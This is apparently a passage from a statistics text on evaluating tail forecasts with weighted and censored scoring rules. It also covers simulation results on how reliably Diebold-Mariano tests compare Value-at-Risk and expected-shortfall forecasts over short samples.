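Lerch and colleagues doubt that even the proper weighted scores are worth using in a test. A weighted score discards information, and by the Neyman-Pearson argument it is hard to find a more powerful test than one based on the ordinary log score when one of the forecasts is true. In their US data, weighting the tail of interest generally made the p-values larger, although they used a weighted CRPS rather than a weighted log score.

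They also designed two simulations to be more favorable to tail weighting, with forecasts that differ only above zero. The first, mentioned earlier for the CRPS, compares a normal forecast with an equal mixture of that forecast and the fat-tailed true distribution. The second swaps the roles of the normal and fat-tailed distributions. The mixture is the better forecast in both.

When the truth was normal, the test with censored scores picked the mixture more often as the threshold rose. When the truth had the fat tail, a higher threshold made the test pick the mixture less often and the normal forecast more often. If no observation exceeds the threshold, the censored score depends only on how much probability each forecast puts above it, so the forecast with the lighter tail scores higher. When the truth was normal, the better forecast also had the lighter tail, which probably explains at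 least part of the apparent gain.

Holzmann and Klar (2016), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, reply that these simulations miss the purpose of weighting. Both forecasts were correct below zero, so ignoring that region could not help. Weighting is meant for cases where a forecast may be good in the region of interest but bad elsewhere, and the user cares only about that region.

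de Punder, Diks and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, illustrate this with a game. A vase holds one silver ball, two orange and three blue, and Jim wins a car if he draws the silver one. Jim believes that the numbers are one, four and one, while his friend Pam believes that they are two, one and three. Pam's forecast is closer to the truth by 0.203 nats, mainly because she is right about the blue balls. But Jim has the right chance of winning the car, and Pam's is twice too high. If we censor the outcome to "silver" or "not silver", Jim's forecast is better by 0.070 nats.

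For 80% power, the sample-size formula gives about 245 draws for the ordinary test to detect Pam's advantage and about 184 for the censored test to detect Jim's. With several hundred draws, the ordinary test would probably reject the null hypothesis in Pam's favor and the censored test in Jim's. Both results would be correct because the tests compare the forecasts by different criteria.

The Neyman-Pearson lemma also has a counterpart for comparing forecasts within one region. Suppose the null and alternative hypotheses specify different densities inside the region and leave the shape outside it open. Holzmann and Klar show that the most powerful test then uses the difference in censored likelihood scores, and de Punder and colleagues extend this to time series. The difference in conditional likelihood scores does not give the most powerful test. As with the original lemma, one of the two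 densities has to be exactly right, though here only within the region.

So the choice of score can't rest on power alone. If both forecasts are reasonable everywhere, the ordinary log score is better because it uses more of the data, even for a user who worries about the tails. If one forecast may have serious faults that the user doesn't care about, the censored score is better, provided enough outcomes in the sample fall in the region.

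Scoring with a fixed threshold also may not show how quickly the forecast probabilities decline far beyond it. *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference* (2026) points out that two forecasts with different tail indices can be hard to tell apart with a fixed threshold. It instead divides the exceedances by the threshold and scores them as the threshold rises.

### A year or two of tail forecasts

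Bank regulators usually look at forecasts of a quantile instead of a whole density. The standard loss for a forecast x of the p-quantile is

(1 − p) × (x − y) if y ≤ x, and p × (y − x) otherwise.

Bauer (2025), in *Evaluating Financial Tail Risk Forecasts*, used simulations to measure how well the Diebold-Mariano test works with this loss. In the simplest design, returns follow a t distribution with four degrees of freedom and a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster knows this and reports a 1% quantile of −2.65. The other assumes a normal distribution and reports −2.33, which understates the risk. On a portfolio of $1 million with a daily standard deviation of 1%, their Value-at-Risk figures would be $26,147 and $22,995.

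The normal forecast has the smaller loss, by 0.0032, when the day's return is above both quantiles, and the correct forecast has the smaller loss, by 0.32, when the return is below both. As with the prediction intervals discussed earlier, the result depends on a few days with very low returns, since only about four returns in a year of 251 days should fall below −2.33.

Bauer ran two-sided 5% tests on 50,000 samples, first for the quantile alone and then with a loss that evaluates the quantile and the expected shortfall together. These are the percentages of samples in which the test significantly favoured each forecast at the 1% level:

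| Days | Quantile: correct forecast | Quantile: normal forecast | Both measures: correct forecast | Both measures: normal forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 251 | 0.9 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 8.6 |
| 500 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.4 | 1.4 | 8.3 | 1.1 |
| 2,500 | 15.2 | 0.3 | 36.1 | 0.1 |

With one or two years of data, a significant result is more likely to favour the wrong forecast than the right one. Even with ten years, the test has little power for the quantile alone, although adding the expected shortfall helps. The one-year results are worse when volatility changes. The quantile test then favoured the wrong forecast in 10.1% of samples and the right one in 0.5%. At the 10% level, where bad days are more common, the test in the simpler design favoured the right forecast in 18% of one-year samples and 77% of ten-year samples, and almost never favoured the wrong one.

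Bauer also considers a bank that deliberately understates its risk by submitting its 2.5% quantile as its 1% quantile. The test detects this in 5% of samples after one year and in 37% after four. It detects an overcautious bank, which submits its 0.5% quantile instead, in 14% of samples after one year. Several years of forecasts would make the test more reliable, but Bauer points out that the market may change in that time.

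Bauer warns that bootstrapped critical values may also be unreliable, because many short samples do not resemble the process that generated them. But the simulations with changing volatility used the bootstrap only to estimate the variance, which does not correct for skewness. Coelho bootstrapped the whole statistic, in blocks of ten days, for the stock-market comparison described earlier. The share of significant results that favoured the less cautious model fell from 73% to 51%. Of those results, 12.9% still contradicted the ranking on the remaining days, down from 18.4%.
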